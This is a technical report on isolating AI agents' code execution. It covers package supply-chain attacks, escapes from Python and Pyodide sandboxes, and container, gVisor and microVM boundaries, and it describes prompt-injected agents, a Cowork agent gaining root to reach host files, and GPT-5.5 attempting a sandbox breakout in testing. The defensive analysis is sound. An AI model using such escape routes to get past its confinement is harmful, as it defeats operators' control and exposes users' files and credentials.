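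In March 2026 attackers published hostile versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python library that connects programs to many language models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token that leaked through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) reports that the code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the affected part of the library. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, so its code ran whenever Python started. This file came inside a wheel (Coopersmith, 2026, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*), so a rule that allowed only wheels would have let it through.

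PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the hostile LiteLLM versions were uploaded and blocked them 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then they had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates from LiteLLM's normal traffic that 40–50% of installations specified no version and so received the newest. An agent that runs `pip install` with only a package name also gets the newest version.

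A wave of attacks in May 2026 hit packages related to the chart service's work. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) describes how an attacker took over the account behind the AntV charting libraries and related packages, one of which had about 1.1 million weekly downloads. The attacker published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, nearly all within 22 minutes. A lifecycle script started the malware, which searched for more than 20 kinds of credentials and tried to escape from Docker containers through a control connection to the host.

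Most of this malware went after credentials. In a sandbox that holds none, it would find little beyond the user's files and whatever the network lets it reach. Some attackers want more than credentials. A hostile release of a Python library for the cryptocurrency exchange dYdX fetched commands from the attacker's server as soon as a program imported it, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised dYdX npm and PyPI Packages Deliver Wallet Stealers and RAT Malware* (2026). If the sandbox can connect to that server, the attacker gets live control of code inside it.

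### What each defence leaves open

Many defences are pip or npm settings. These protect developers well against accidents, but a misled model can override them with a command-line option. The operator should therefore enforce the rules on the package mirror, outside the sandbox, and block every other route to a registry.

The simplest measure is to install the packages in advance. The operator builds one image with pandas, openpyxl and similar libraries, tests it, and starts every session from it, so no outside package enters during a session. The operator still has to install packages when building the image, and a nightly build that fetches the newest versions could have put the malicious LiteLLM release into every session the next day. But an image that nobody rebuilds accumulates known vulnerabilities.

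Pinning packages with a lock file makes the build predictable. The file records each package's exact version and a hash, a checksum that changes if anyone alters the archive. The installer rejects any archive that doesn't match its hash. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records versions but not hashes. A version recorded in the lock file may still be unsafe, and the file covers only packages chosen in advance. If the agent requests any other package, the mirror can offer a single approved version.

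Old pinned versions need attention because agents don't notice them. In Bagmar and Saraf's test, every agent installed the versions with known vulnerabilities in every run. Sonnet 4.6 refused one of these versions in only 2 of 10 runs without instructions to check, but in all 10 when prompted to check versions against known vulnerabilities. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that does this check without relying on the model. It blocks outdated versions when the agent writes them into a project file, before installation begins.

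A curated list limits installation to packages the operator has approved. It stops lookalikes and invented names, because neither is on the list. It doesn't stop a takeover of an approved project, and the operator also has to approve every package that the listed ones require. This may be manageable for Python data work, but npm packages have dozens of dependencies each, so approving them soon becomes a large, ongoing task.

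A waiting period works well against takeovers. The installer or mirror ignores any release younger than, say, three days, which gives researchers time to find malware and the registry time to remove it. A three-day wait would have kept out the LiteLLM releases and those of another library, telnyx, which PyPI blocked after 3 hours 42 minutes. Waiting has become a common default. According to Robert, pnpm has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026, and GitHub's update service Dependabot has waited three days since July.

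The delay does little against malware that stays undetected for longer than the delay lasts. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had been publishing malicious npm packages since August 2023. Waiting also holds back urgent security fixes. Dependabot exempts these fixes from its delay, and an operator's mirror needs a similar exception. A person or a vulnerability database should trigger that exception, not the agent.

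Allowing only wheels, or turning off lifecycle scripts in npm, prevents a package's code from running during installation. This matters most when packages are installed somewhere more sensitive than the sandbox, such as the operator's build server. Inside the sandbox the gain is small, since the model usually imports a package moments after installing it, which runs the package's code anyway. These restrictions can also break packages that have no wheel for a given system or that need their scripts to compile a component.

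Attackers design packages to evade the scanners that look for suspicious code. PyPI gets 700–800 new projects a day and depends on outside researchers to scan them. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 lookalike packages, some imitating AI coding tools, that stole keys immediately but delayed their second stage by 48 to 96 hours on ordinary machines. A scanner that runs a package for a few minutes would miss that stage. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (December 2026) reported malware that stays locked until certain other packages are present, so a scan of a single archive could find nothing.

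A provenance attestation, a signed record of which project and build process produced a package, does not guarantee that the package is safe either. In May 2026 attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published hostile versions with valid attestations, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). The attestations were accurate because the hostile versions had come through the project's own build process.

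Bagmar and Saraf built a program that inspects each `pip install` command before it runs. It compares package names with popular ones, looks for unapproved registries and checks a vulnerability database. It stopped ten of their eleven attacks, and its name and source checks wrongly flagged only five of the 1,000 most downloaded packages. But they had built it for these same attacks, so the result is weak evidence about new ones, and an agent that installs through a different command bypasses it. Its checks also would not have stopped the LiteLLM release in the first hour, when the name and registry were right and nobody had reported it.

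The remaining measure limits the damage if a hostile package does get in. Wang and Zheng propose splitting an agent's task into stages, and point out that an npm installation needs network access that the next step should not keep. An operator can install packages with access to the mirror but not to user files or credentials, then cut off the network before loading any data. Code that runs during installation then has no user files or credentials to steal, and code that runs when the package is imported can't send data out.

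This order doesn't fit the chart service directly, because the need for openpyxl became clear only after the user had uploaded `sales.xlsx`. The operator can instead start a second, empty sandbox, install the package there and copy the resulting files into the session. This adds delay and some engineering work, and it can't prevent the package from altering figures in the user's chart or remaining in the session for later tasks.

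### Forbidding installation or allowing it

A malicious user of a public service can already make the model write harmful code, so the sandbox has to withstand arbitrary programs whether or not it allows packages. Being able to install packages adds fairly little to what this user can do. The added risk falls mainly on honest users, whose files are exposed to code written by strangers.

If the operator forbids installation, a package's author can't get code into the sandbox through an install, and the sandbox no longer needs access to a registry. To enforce the ban, the operator has to close the network, not just remove the pip command. A model can write its own files, so it can also unpack a package that a user uploads.

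How much usefulness is lost depends on the tasks. A chart service handles the same few file formats, and a capable model can often manage without a missing library. For example, an `.xlsx` file is a compressed folder of text files that Python can read with its standard library, though the program will be longer and more prone to error. But the model in Cheng and colleagues' chemistry task needed specialist software that it could hardly have rewritten during the task.

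For the chart service, an image with preinstalled packages and installation disabled is still the better choice. It rules out attacks that depend on the model choosing a package. The operator can log which missing packages programs try to import and add the frequently requested ones at the next rebuild.

A general coding agent can't work this way, because installing a project's dependencies is part of its job. For such an agent, the operator should allow installation only from the mirror, with a waiting period of several days, and keep credentials and unrelated user data out of the environment. The waiting period protects against the best-documented compromises of 2026 with little downside. Keeping credentials and user data out limits the damage from malicious packages that get past it.

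## Can Python or WebAssembly confine the code by itself?

Several developers who built sandboxes inside Python now advise against using them for hostile code. These sandboxes run the code in one ordinary interpreter process and remove the functions that open files, start programs or use the network. Newcomers often think of this approach first, and developers have tried it for decades. It needs no container or virtual machine and adds almost no start-up time.

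### Removing the dangerous functions

Developers usually combine several techniques to confine Python code. With restricted built-ins, a sandbox replaces Python's standard set of built-in functions with a shorter one, which can leave out functions such as `open`, which opens files. An import blocklist blocks modules such as `os`, which gives access to files and processes. An allowlist is stricter because it blocks every module the operator hasn't named. A syntax-tree filter parses the program into a tree of operations before running it and rejects it if any operation is forbidden.

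In the agent library smolagents, the model writes its actions as Python code. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the library's local executor walks through the code's syntax tree and carries out each operation itself. It raises an error at any operation its developers have not defined, permits only listed imports, and stops a loop after a million iterations.

Such rules are hard to make complete because Python objects hold links to one another. When a sandbox removes the name `open`, the function itself stays in memory because Python's own libraries need it. A function keeps a link to the variables of the module that defined it, and an error report keeps links to the functions that were running at the time. Programmers use these links for debugging, but hostile code can follow them to things the sandbox was meant to remove. For example, the `random` module holds a link to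 `os`. smolagents blocks that route, but its developers have to find every such route before attackers do.

A filter for Python syntax also can't inspect compiled extensions, and much of pandas and the libraries beneath it is compiled C code. The chart service needs pandas, which can open files and web addresses by itself because its purpose is to load data. Once the operator allowlists it, the ban on `open` achieves little. Hugging Face gives a similar example in which a program could use an image library to save thousands of pictures until the disk was full, with each step permitted. *Autonomous AI Agents*, from the security firm NCC Group, warns that widening the smolagents import list can lead to serious vulnerabilities. The firm would limit the model's Python to logic, arithmetic, text handling and calls to purpose-built tools.

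### What happened to pysandbox and smolagents

*The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013), a message to Python's developers, gives the most detailed account of a failed attempt. Stinner had worked for three years on pysandbox, which was meant to succeed rexec and Bastion, two early Python modules for restricted execution. Replying in the same discussion, Nick Coghlan (2013) called those modules "long dead" and recalled that several developers had told Stinner from the start that pysandbox wouldn't work.

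Stinner released version 1.0 of the sandbox in June 2010. Three months later somebody escaped by altering the table of built-in functions that the sandbox relied on. Stinner blocked the operations involved, but another operation soon turned out to have the same effect. In 2013 participants in a security challenge found two more flaws in less than a day. One arose because Python prints the faulty line in its error message when it can't compile code, so a function that seemed unrelated to files could reveal their contents. The other let code reach the trusted program's variables through an error report.

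Stinner took the error-message flaw as proof that nobody could build a safe sandbox inside the standard Python interpreter. A single bug in the interpreter's core, then more than 126,000 lines of C, could let code escape. Each fix also removed more of the language. For example, programs could no longer delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures. Stinner judged pysandbox useless for anything more complex than a short sum. It also lost its time limit, because the limit couldn't interrupt long calculations in C code.

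Stinner concluded that the whole Python process belongs inside an external sandbox. The warning at the top of the project page for vstinner's *pysandbox* reads "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, offers a design of this kind. The untrusted program runs in a separate process that performs no input or output itself. That process passes each request to a trusted outer program, which decides whether to carry it out.

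Hugging Face changed its description of smolagents only recently. In the edition for version 1.25.0, Hugging Face's *Python code executors* called the local executor "suitable for running untrusted code". In the edition for version 1.26.0, Hugging Face states that it "is not a security sandbox" and sends developers with untrusted code to a remote executor. Outsiders had by then found several ways out:

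- In version 1.14.0, code could escape through modules and functions on the allowlist, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.
- OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes an escape through special attributes, the links that Python objects carry by default. The attacker needs a prompt injection to make the agent write the code.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that the repair of the special-attributes flaw was incomplete.

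The local executor still catches many of a model's accidental errors, and Hugging Face had seen no damage in its own use of it. But the check runs in the same process, with the same permissions, as the code it checks, so nothing else stops a program that gets past it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found a related weakness in four popular open-source agents, all of which controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed untrusted input.

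### How WebAssembly moves the boundary

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that browsers can run at close to native speed. Its designers assumed that the code might be hostile, because browsers load code from strangers on almost every page.

A WebAssembly program, called a module, gets one continuous block of memory, its linear memory. The runtime, the software that executes the module, checks that every read and write stays inside this block. A module also can't make system calls. It can affect things outside its memory only by calling functions that the embedding program supplies, so it can't open a file unless one of those functions does. These limits apply to compiled C code as well as Python, provided both run inside the module.

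Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) explains how it connects to code outside WebAssembly. Its compiler, Emscripten, also generates a JavaScript layer that supplies the functions Python normally gets from an operating system. For example, the folders and files that Python code uses are JavaScript data in memory. The layer also includes functions that let compiled code run JavaScript in the embedding program, and Pyodide has a bridge that lets Python use JavaScript objects directly.

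If hostile code crosses from Pyodide into JavaScript, what it can access depends on where Pyodide runs. In a browser, it can reach the web page, but the browser confines the page. On a server, developers often run Pyodide in Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside a browser and normally gives it the same access to files, processes and environment variables as the rest of the application. WebAssembly's memory checks don't prevent this even when they work correctly, because the code leaves through a function that the embedding program supplied.

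### Escapes from n8n, Grist and five other products

n8n, a platform for automating office workflows, ran its users' Python in Pyodide. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail*, anyone with permission to create or edit workflows could run commands on the host with the permissions of the n8n process. The flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 up to 2.0.0. n8n's remedy was to run Python in a separate task runner. As Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* records, the runner was optional from version 1.111.0 and became the default only in 2.0.0, so operators of the versions in between had to switch it on themselves.

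Grist is a spreadsheet program whose formulas are written in Python. A malicious document could start programs on the server if the operator had chosen the Pyodide sandbox. MITRE's record, *CVE-2026-24002* (2026), states that Pyodide on Node.js "does not have a useful sandbox barrier". Grist 1.7.9 instead runs Pyodide under Deno, a JavaScript runtime that blocks access to files, the network and other programs unless the operator permits it. Tokarev (2026) points out in *Cellbreak* that one setting bypasses Deno and brings the risk back. Grist's own hosted service was using gVisor, which answers most of the sandboxed code's system calls in place of the host's kernel.

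Tokarev and Pearl of the security company Cyera found the same weakness in seven products. Each restricted certain Python modules or functions but still allowed ctypes, a standard module for calling compiled functions, which code could use to reach JavaScript.

| Product | Purpose | JavaScript runtime | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow automation | Node.js | Python moved to a separate runner |
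| Grist | Spreadsheet | Node.js | Pyodide moved to Deno |
| Cohere Terrarium | Running model-written code | Node.js | Project archived with this flaw unrepaired |
| smolagents, WebAssembly option | Building agents | Deno | Option removed |
| langchain-sandbox | Running model-written code | Deno | Project archived |
| stlite | Data apps, including desktop apps | Node.js, as an option | No code change |
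| cibuildwheel | Building and testing Python packages | Node.js, for its Pyodide tests | No code change |

The developers of stlite and cibuildwheel held that whoever deploys the software is responsible for isolation. This is more reasonable for them than for a public code interpreter, because both tools normally run code their users have chosen. Tokarev and Pearl looked for products built on this pattern, so seven out of seven is not a failure rate for Pyodide in general, but it does show that experienced teams in quite different fields made the same mistake.

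Deno's protection depends on how narrow its permissions are. By default, smolagents let Deno start other programs so that agents could use their tools, and escaped code inherited that permission. The researchers report that one call in langchain-sandbox bypassed the Deno setting that controls starting programs. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* lists two problems with a Pyodide tool from Pydantic, which makes a widely used Python library: an unrestricted bridge to JavaScript and a network permission broad enough to reach services on the local machine. Pydantic archived the tool in January 2026. Its *MCP Run Python* explains that the company saw no safe way to run Python in Pyodide "with reasonable latency".

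For products that keep Pyodide, Tokarev and Pearl recommend allowlisting modules, removing ctypes where it isn't needed, and using a Pyodide build without the functions that run JavaScript or shell commands. They would still put the whole program in a separate process or container with few permissions.

### The case for a small set of functions

Supporters of WebAssembly can reply that these products failed because they connected it to a large JavaScript environment. If a module can call only a handful of functions, its developer has far less to check than with the whole of Python.

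*Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a sandbox built on this principle. It uses MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers, and the WebAssembly runtime wasmtime, without JavaScript. The code that connects Python to outside functions is 78 lines of C. It is also compiled into the WebAssembly module, so Willison expects a bug in it to end the run with an error without damaging the host.

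wasmtime can cap the module's memory directly. It limits computation with "fuel", an allowance that the module uses up as it executes operations. Willison set the default to 20 million units but found it hard to judge how much work that represents. The sandbox can also keep a persistent session, because the interpreter inside waits for a function outside to hand it the next piece of code.

This is a much better design than a blocklist inside Python, because a bug in the Python interpreter no longer gives an attacker access to the host. The operator still has to trust wasmtime, which is much longer than 78 lines, and every function the module may call. A function that fetches any web address would give hostile code a network connection, even if the memory checks were sound. There is also little evidence so far that Willison's version is secure. It is an alpha release, and in the main attack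 Willison describes, GPT-5.5 tried to break out and had not succeeded. Willison is comfortable using it but doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk, and hopes that a company with a professional security team will build its own.

### What WebAssembly suits, and what it costs

A small WebAssembly sandbox is well suited to short calculations. A service that only converts units, checks a sum or rearranges a list needs no files, no network and few libraries. MicroPython isn't enough for the chart service, because it includes only a small part of Python's standard library and can't run pandas.

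Pyodide can run pandas and Matplotlib, but any package that contains C code must be compiled specially for it. For years Pyodide's maintainers did this themselves for more than 300 packages. Willison (2026) reports in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide* that, since version 314.0, package authors can publish these builds on PyPI. This will make more packages available, but only as fast as authors publish them. Ordinary pip doesn't work in Pyodide, as a pip maintainer noted in the discussion of the packaging standard *PEP 783*, so an agent that runs `pip install` needs a modified installer.

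Programs that rely on threads or start other programs will often fail in Pyodide as well. Pyodide supports direct network connections only in Node.js, as an experimental feature introduced in version 314.0. In the forum thread *What is best suited as sandbox, between GVisor and Pyodide?*, a Grist developer said Pyodide is easier to install than gVisor but a bit sluggish to open, and that Pyodide isn't intended for sandboxing on a server.

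Pyodide is designed to run in the browser, which could work for the chart service. The user's browser would load Pyodide, open `sales.xlsx` and run the model's program, so the operator's server would never execute it. A malicious user could then attack only their own computer. An honest user whose spreadsheet contains a planted instruction would still need protection, because the program could use whatever the web page can use. The operator should run it in an isolated page that has no access to the user's login and can't contact outside addresses. The user's device would also limit how large the files and how long the calculations could be.

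If the operator wants to draw the charts on a server, the practical choice is ordinary Python with pandas, running inside a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces. Pyodide would bring back the JavaScript problem, and MicroPython lacks the libraries.

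## Container, user-space kernel or virtual machine: what should separate the code from the host?

When the chart service's program reads `sales.xlsx`, Python makes a system call to open the file. Every boundary outside Python acts on such calls, and the designs differ mainly in which program handles them. That program controls whether the code can open the file, but it also has bugs, which hostile code can try to trigger by repeatedly sending it unusual requests. Linux, the usual kernel, has tens of millions of lines of code, so hostile code can still take over the host through a kernel flaw even if the operator sets every file permission correctly.

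### A process confined by seccomp and Landlock

In the lightest design, the interpreter runs as an ordinary process that has given up most of its rights. Linux has two features for this, seccomp and Landlock, and neither needs administrator rights. seccomp attaches a filter to a process, and the kernel runs the filter at every system call. The filter can check which call the program is making and any simple arguments, such as numbers, but it can't check a file name, because the call contains only the name's address in memory. It can therefore forbid whole kinds of call but can't allow access to `sales.xlsx` while blocking access to a file of passwords. Landlock can, because the process lists the folders it may read and write before the untrusted code starts, and the kernel then denies it access to all others.

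When the chart program tries to open `sales.xlsx`, the filter allows the call and the host's kernel looks up the file. Landlock checks that the file is in a permitted folder, and the kernel then opens it.

Sandlock, a tool that Wang and Zheng presented in May 2026, combines these features and divides decisions between the kernel and a supervising process. The operator sets fixed rules in advance, such as permitted folders and forbidden system calls, and the kernel enforces them alone through Landlock or seccomp, with almost no overhead per call. Other decisions depend on what the program does while it runs, such as which server it tries to reach. For these, seccomp pauses the call and passes it to the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox and can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out for the program.

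Sandlock's supervisor copies a server's address once, checks the copy and connects to it on the program's behalf, which closes an old loophole. If the supervisor checked the address and then let the program's own call continue, the kernel would read the address again, and another thread of the program could have changed it in between. The supervisor refuses any call for which it can't rule out such a race. It can also redirect the program's writes to a separate folder, so the operator can keep or discard them afterwards, and it can tighten the rules during a run, for example by cutting off the network once an installation has finished.

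Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the startup time of a trivial command on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor and Linux 6.18. The in-memory database Redis ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside, within measurement noise. With network traffic supervised, a short message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20. Python, Node, make and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

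An attacker can escape through a single flaw, either in the part of the host's kernel that permitted calls can reach or in Sandlock's own roughly 7,000 lines of Rust. Wang and Zheng don't claim that Sandlock protects against kernel flaws. They built it for a developer's own machine, where an agent may start dozens of short commands a minute. They recommend a microVM for running hostile customers' sessions on shared infrastructure.

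### A container

A Linux feature called namespaces gives a container its own view of files, network and processes. The container's folder tree holds only what the operator put there, so a program inside it has no path to another customer's file, whereas under Landlock the program could name the file but the kernel would refuse to open it. When a program in the container opens `sales.xlsx`, the host's kernel looks it up in this smaller tree and opens it with the same code it uses for every other program.

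A careful operator also limits the container's privileges. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into several dozen capabilities, and a container can start without most of them. A user namespace maps root inside the container to an ordinary account on the host. Docker, the best-known container software, adds a seccomp filter by default.

A program called a runtime, usually runc, arranges all this and then starts the interpreter. No extra software handles the calls after that, so containers run at close to native speed (Wu, Gu and colleagues, *ParaCell*, 2026). They also run almost any Linux program. The main objection to containers is that a single flaw in the shared kernel can compromise every tenant on the server (*Aquifer*, 2026).

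The container runtime is a second target. In November 2025 the maintainers of runc disclosed three flaws in how it prepares a container. A hostile image or configuration could let code escape the container by redirecting file operations that runc performed with the host's privileges. Operators who built their own images and used user namespaces were much less exposed than those who ran images from strangers. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects graphics processors (GPUs) to containers, had similar escape flaws in 2024 and 2025 because privileged set-up code on the host trusted something that the image controlled. The chart service needs no GPU, so it should not have one attached.

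### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, works with ordinary container images but keeps the program away from the host's kernel. Its main part, the Sentry, is an ordinary process that acts as the kernel for a single sandbox.

When the chart program tries to open `sales.xlsx`, gVisor intercepts the call and hands it to the Sentry. According to gVisor's overview, the Sentry never passes a program's call through to the host. It handles the call in its own code and makes only the host calls it needs to do so. In the original design, the Sentry couldn't open outside files itself and had to send slow requests to a helper process, the Gofer. A change that gVisor (2023) announced gives the Sentry direct access to the sandbox's own files by default.

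An attacker usually has to find two flaws, one in the Sentry and one in the host's kernel. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry can use only a restricted set of host calls, so the second flaw must be in a part of the kernel that those calls reach. Most of the Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C.

Interception slows every call. At the Chinese payments company Ant, an intercepted call took about 800 nanoseconds, against about 70 for a native call (gVisor, 2021). If loading the spreadsheet took 10,000 calls, the difference would be about 7 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. *Caging the Agents* (2026) covers healthcare agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. It reports that in March 2026 gVisor added roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to the time for sequential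 file reads. Neither delay mattered much, because the agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model response. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, databases and load balancers are likely to slow down, while processor-bound work, such as data processing, is likely to lose little or no speed.

Published benchmarks can be unreliable or out of date. *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026) describes disk tests in which gVisor ran five to six times faster than runc. A gVisor developer replied that something was wrong with those results, and that the project's official performance guide was about six years old and predated the current default method of intercepting system calls.

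Compatibility used to be a stronger objection than speed, because the Sentry has to reproduce every detail of Linux's behaviour that any program relies on. The largest public test comes from Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the results of 74,379 programming tasks run under both runc and gVisor. The success rate was 86.78% under runc and 85.18% under gVisor, rising to 86.91% after repairs. One terminal program left a processor core idle under runc but kept it 96.6% busy under gVisor, because gVisor handled a single system call slightly incorrectly. In other cases, the Sentry lacked a system call or system file that a program needed.

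The final figure makes gVisor look somewhat better than it is, since Tencent measured it on the same tasks used to guide the repairs. For untested software, the original gap of 1.6 percentage points is a safer estimate, and it is still small. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents, the Chrome browser, Docker and several language models on GPUs, all inside gVisor. But GPU work weakens the separation, because it still depends on NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel.

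### A microVM

In a microVM, the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel, opens `sales.xlsx` on a virtual disk. If the contents aren't already in its memory, the guest kernel requests numbered blocks from the virtual disk, and a program on the host reads those blocks from one large file, so the host's kernel never receives a request to open `sales.xlsx`.

The virtual machine monitor is a program on the host that works with KVM, a part of Linux that uses the processor's support for virtual machines. A general-purpose monitor emulates most of a PC, and each emulated device adds code that an attacker can probe. Firecracker, which AWS built for its Lambda service, keeps the network and disk devices but leaves out USB and GPU support, as *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) describes. Hostile code may well take over the guest kernel,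 which is an ordinary Linux kernel with the usual flaws. To reach the host, it must then exploit a flaw in KVM, Firecracker or the processor, or something that the operator has shared with the guest.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) chose Firecracker for an agent sandbox because it is the strongest form of isolation that starts fast enough to give each job its own machine. Firecracker also lets the host control exactly which channels the guest gets. Kata Containers runs an ordinary container inside a small virtual machine, so an operator can keep the same images and management tools. Kata can use Firecracker or another virtual machine monitor.

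MicroVMs are a poor fit for the many operators who rent virtual machines. A microVM there runs inside another virtual machine, so the outer system has to help with many operations that the processor would otherwise handle directly. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this nesting more than doubled start-up time and cut the throughput of disk- and network-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3. Tencent gave this penalty as a reason for choosing gVisor, which runs well inside rented machines. Wu and colleagues propose a design, ParaCell, that may reduce the penalty. It keeps a separate kernel for each container without relying on hardware virtualisation, and in nested tests it cut latency by up to 88% compared with Kata-style containers.

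Virtual machines can also use more memory. Hosts usually give them memory in 2-megabyte pieces for speed. When Wu and colleagues recorded Claude Code working on software tasks, these pieces used on average 23.3% more memory than 4-kilobyte pieces would have.

On developers' machines, some sandboxes are much more convenient than others. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of everyday tasks on five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers chose the tests, and some of the lower-scoring products are meant for other uses, such as running a single tool for an agent that stays on the host.

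Tenants can still share resources on the host when each has its own kernel. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports leaks across containers, gVisor and virtual machines when sandboxes start from the same image. The host may keep one copy of a common file in memory for all of them, and a tenant can tell from small timing differences whether another has just used it. This reveals the other tenant's activity but not the contents of `sales.xlsx`. An operator whose customers have very sensitive data can give each customer separate copies of the image files or a separate host.

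### Start-up times in proportion

The last column below gives the start-up times that Wang and Zheng list.

| Design | What opens the file | What an attacker must defeat | What tenants share | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process with seccomp and Landlock (Sandlock) | Host's kernel, after checking the folder | Host's kernel, or the supervisor | Host's kernel and most of the system around it | About 6 ms |
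| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | Host's kernel, in the container's folder tree | Host's kernel, or the runtime | Host's kernel | About 300 ms |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through few calls | Host's kernel, out of direct reach | About 200 ms |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Guest kernel | Usually the guest kernel, then KVM or Firecracker | KVM and the hardware | About 100 ms |

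Wang and Zheng measured only the first figure themselves. They also timed Docker with administrator rights, which took about 44 times as long as Sandlock, but they describe no method for the other three figures. The Firecracker figure is plausible. Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 that it reached a program's own code in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory per machine, and *Tracekit Box* puts boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The order of the three is less certain, because it depends on the image, the hardware and whether timing ends at the first instruction or when Python is ready.

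These differences rarely decide the choice for a data service. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, November 2026) timed a container that needed pandas, the machine-learning library PyTorch and the language-processing library NLTK, with none of its image already on the host. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the libraries. Even with everything on the local disk, importing one library took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, and longer if Python first had to compile it. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the sandbox's memory with the library already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

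An operator who wants faster charts should therefore first keep images on the hosts and load pandas in advance. The chart service also starts a sandbox only once per session. A coding agent that opened a new sandbox for every command would have to wait for each one to start, so cutting the start-up time from 300 milliseconds to 6 would make a visible difference.

### Three products with different people to protect

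Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. None of that code runs on the user's computer, so the boundary protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers apart. Anthropic spent most of its review on the parts it had built around gVisor, reasoning that strong attackers had already tested gVisor and seccomp for years. Anthropic's own network proxy later failed, while gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine monitors proved dependable.

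Claude Code runs on a developer's machine and has to work on the developer's files, so the boundary protects that machine from the agent. Anthropic uses the operating system's process sandboxes, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap builds a restricted environment from namespaces. Both start quickly and leave the developer's tools in place.

They also cover less than a user might assume. The built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, according to Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code. The agent's file tools, any plug-in tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) run directly on the host. A process outside the sandbox also decides whether to sandbox each command, so a planted instruction or a tired user may cause a command to run unsandboxed. For unattended work with all permission prompts turned off, Anthropic tells users to run Claude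 Code in a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that encloses the entire process.

Claude Cowork also must protect the user's machine, but because it serves office workers, it uses a virtual machine with fixed limits. At first the whole agent ran inside, and no outside process could grant exceptions. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's control program out and left only code execution inside. Companies' security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators export activity logs, which is slower than live monitoring.

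### The hole in Cowork's virtual machine

In May 2026 Anthropic said that the virtual machine in the first version of Cowork could access only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder on the host. Two months later, researchers at Accomplish AI found that the Mac version shared the host's entire file system with the virtual machine, for reading and writing, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026). Only root inside the guest could see the shared files. The agent ran without root privileges, so only the guest kernel kept it from reaching them.

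The guest kernel had a known flaw that let an ordinary user become root. In the researchers' test, the agent used it after one short message, then read and wrote files across the Mac, outside the connected folder and without any permission prompt. The files it could access included cloud credentials and login keys. The attack needed no flaw in Apple's virtualisation software.

Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had been running Cowork this way. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) found no confirmed use by attackers. The researchers had not established whether the Windows version was also vulnerable.

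Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no specific fix. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026) explains that the flaw was in Linux rather than Cowork, and that adopting the Linux fix would solve it. That is true of this flaw, but sharing the whole disk was part of Cowork's design, and the next flaw of the same kind would reopen the route. Accomplish AI's Yomtov described a defender who relies on patching as "structurally one bug behind, all the time".

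The researchers recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the wider share read-only. They also advised closing off kernel features that an ordinary guest user doesn't need, which would prevent many such flaws from being exploited. The narrower share matters more because an agent that became root in the guest would find only the files the user had already given it.

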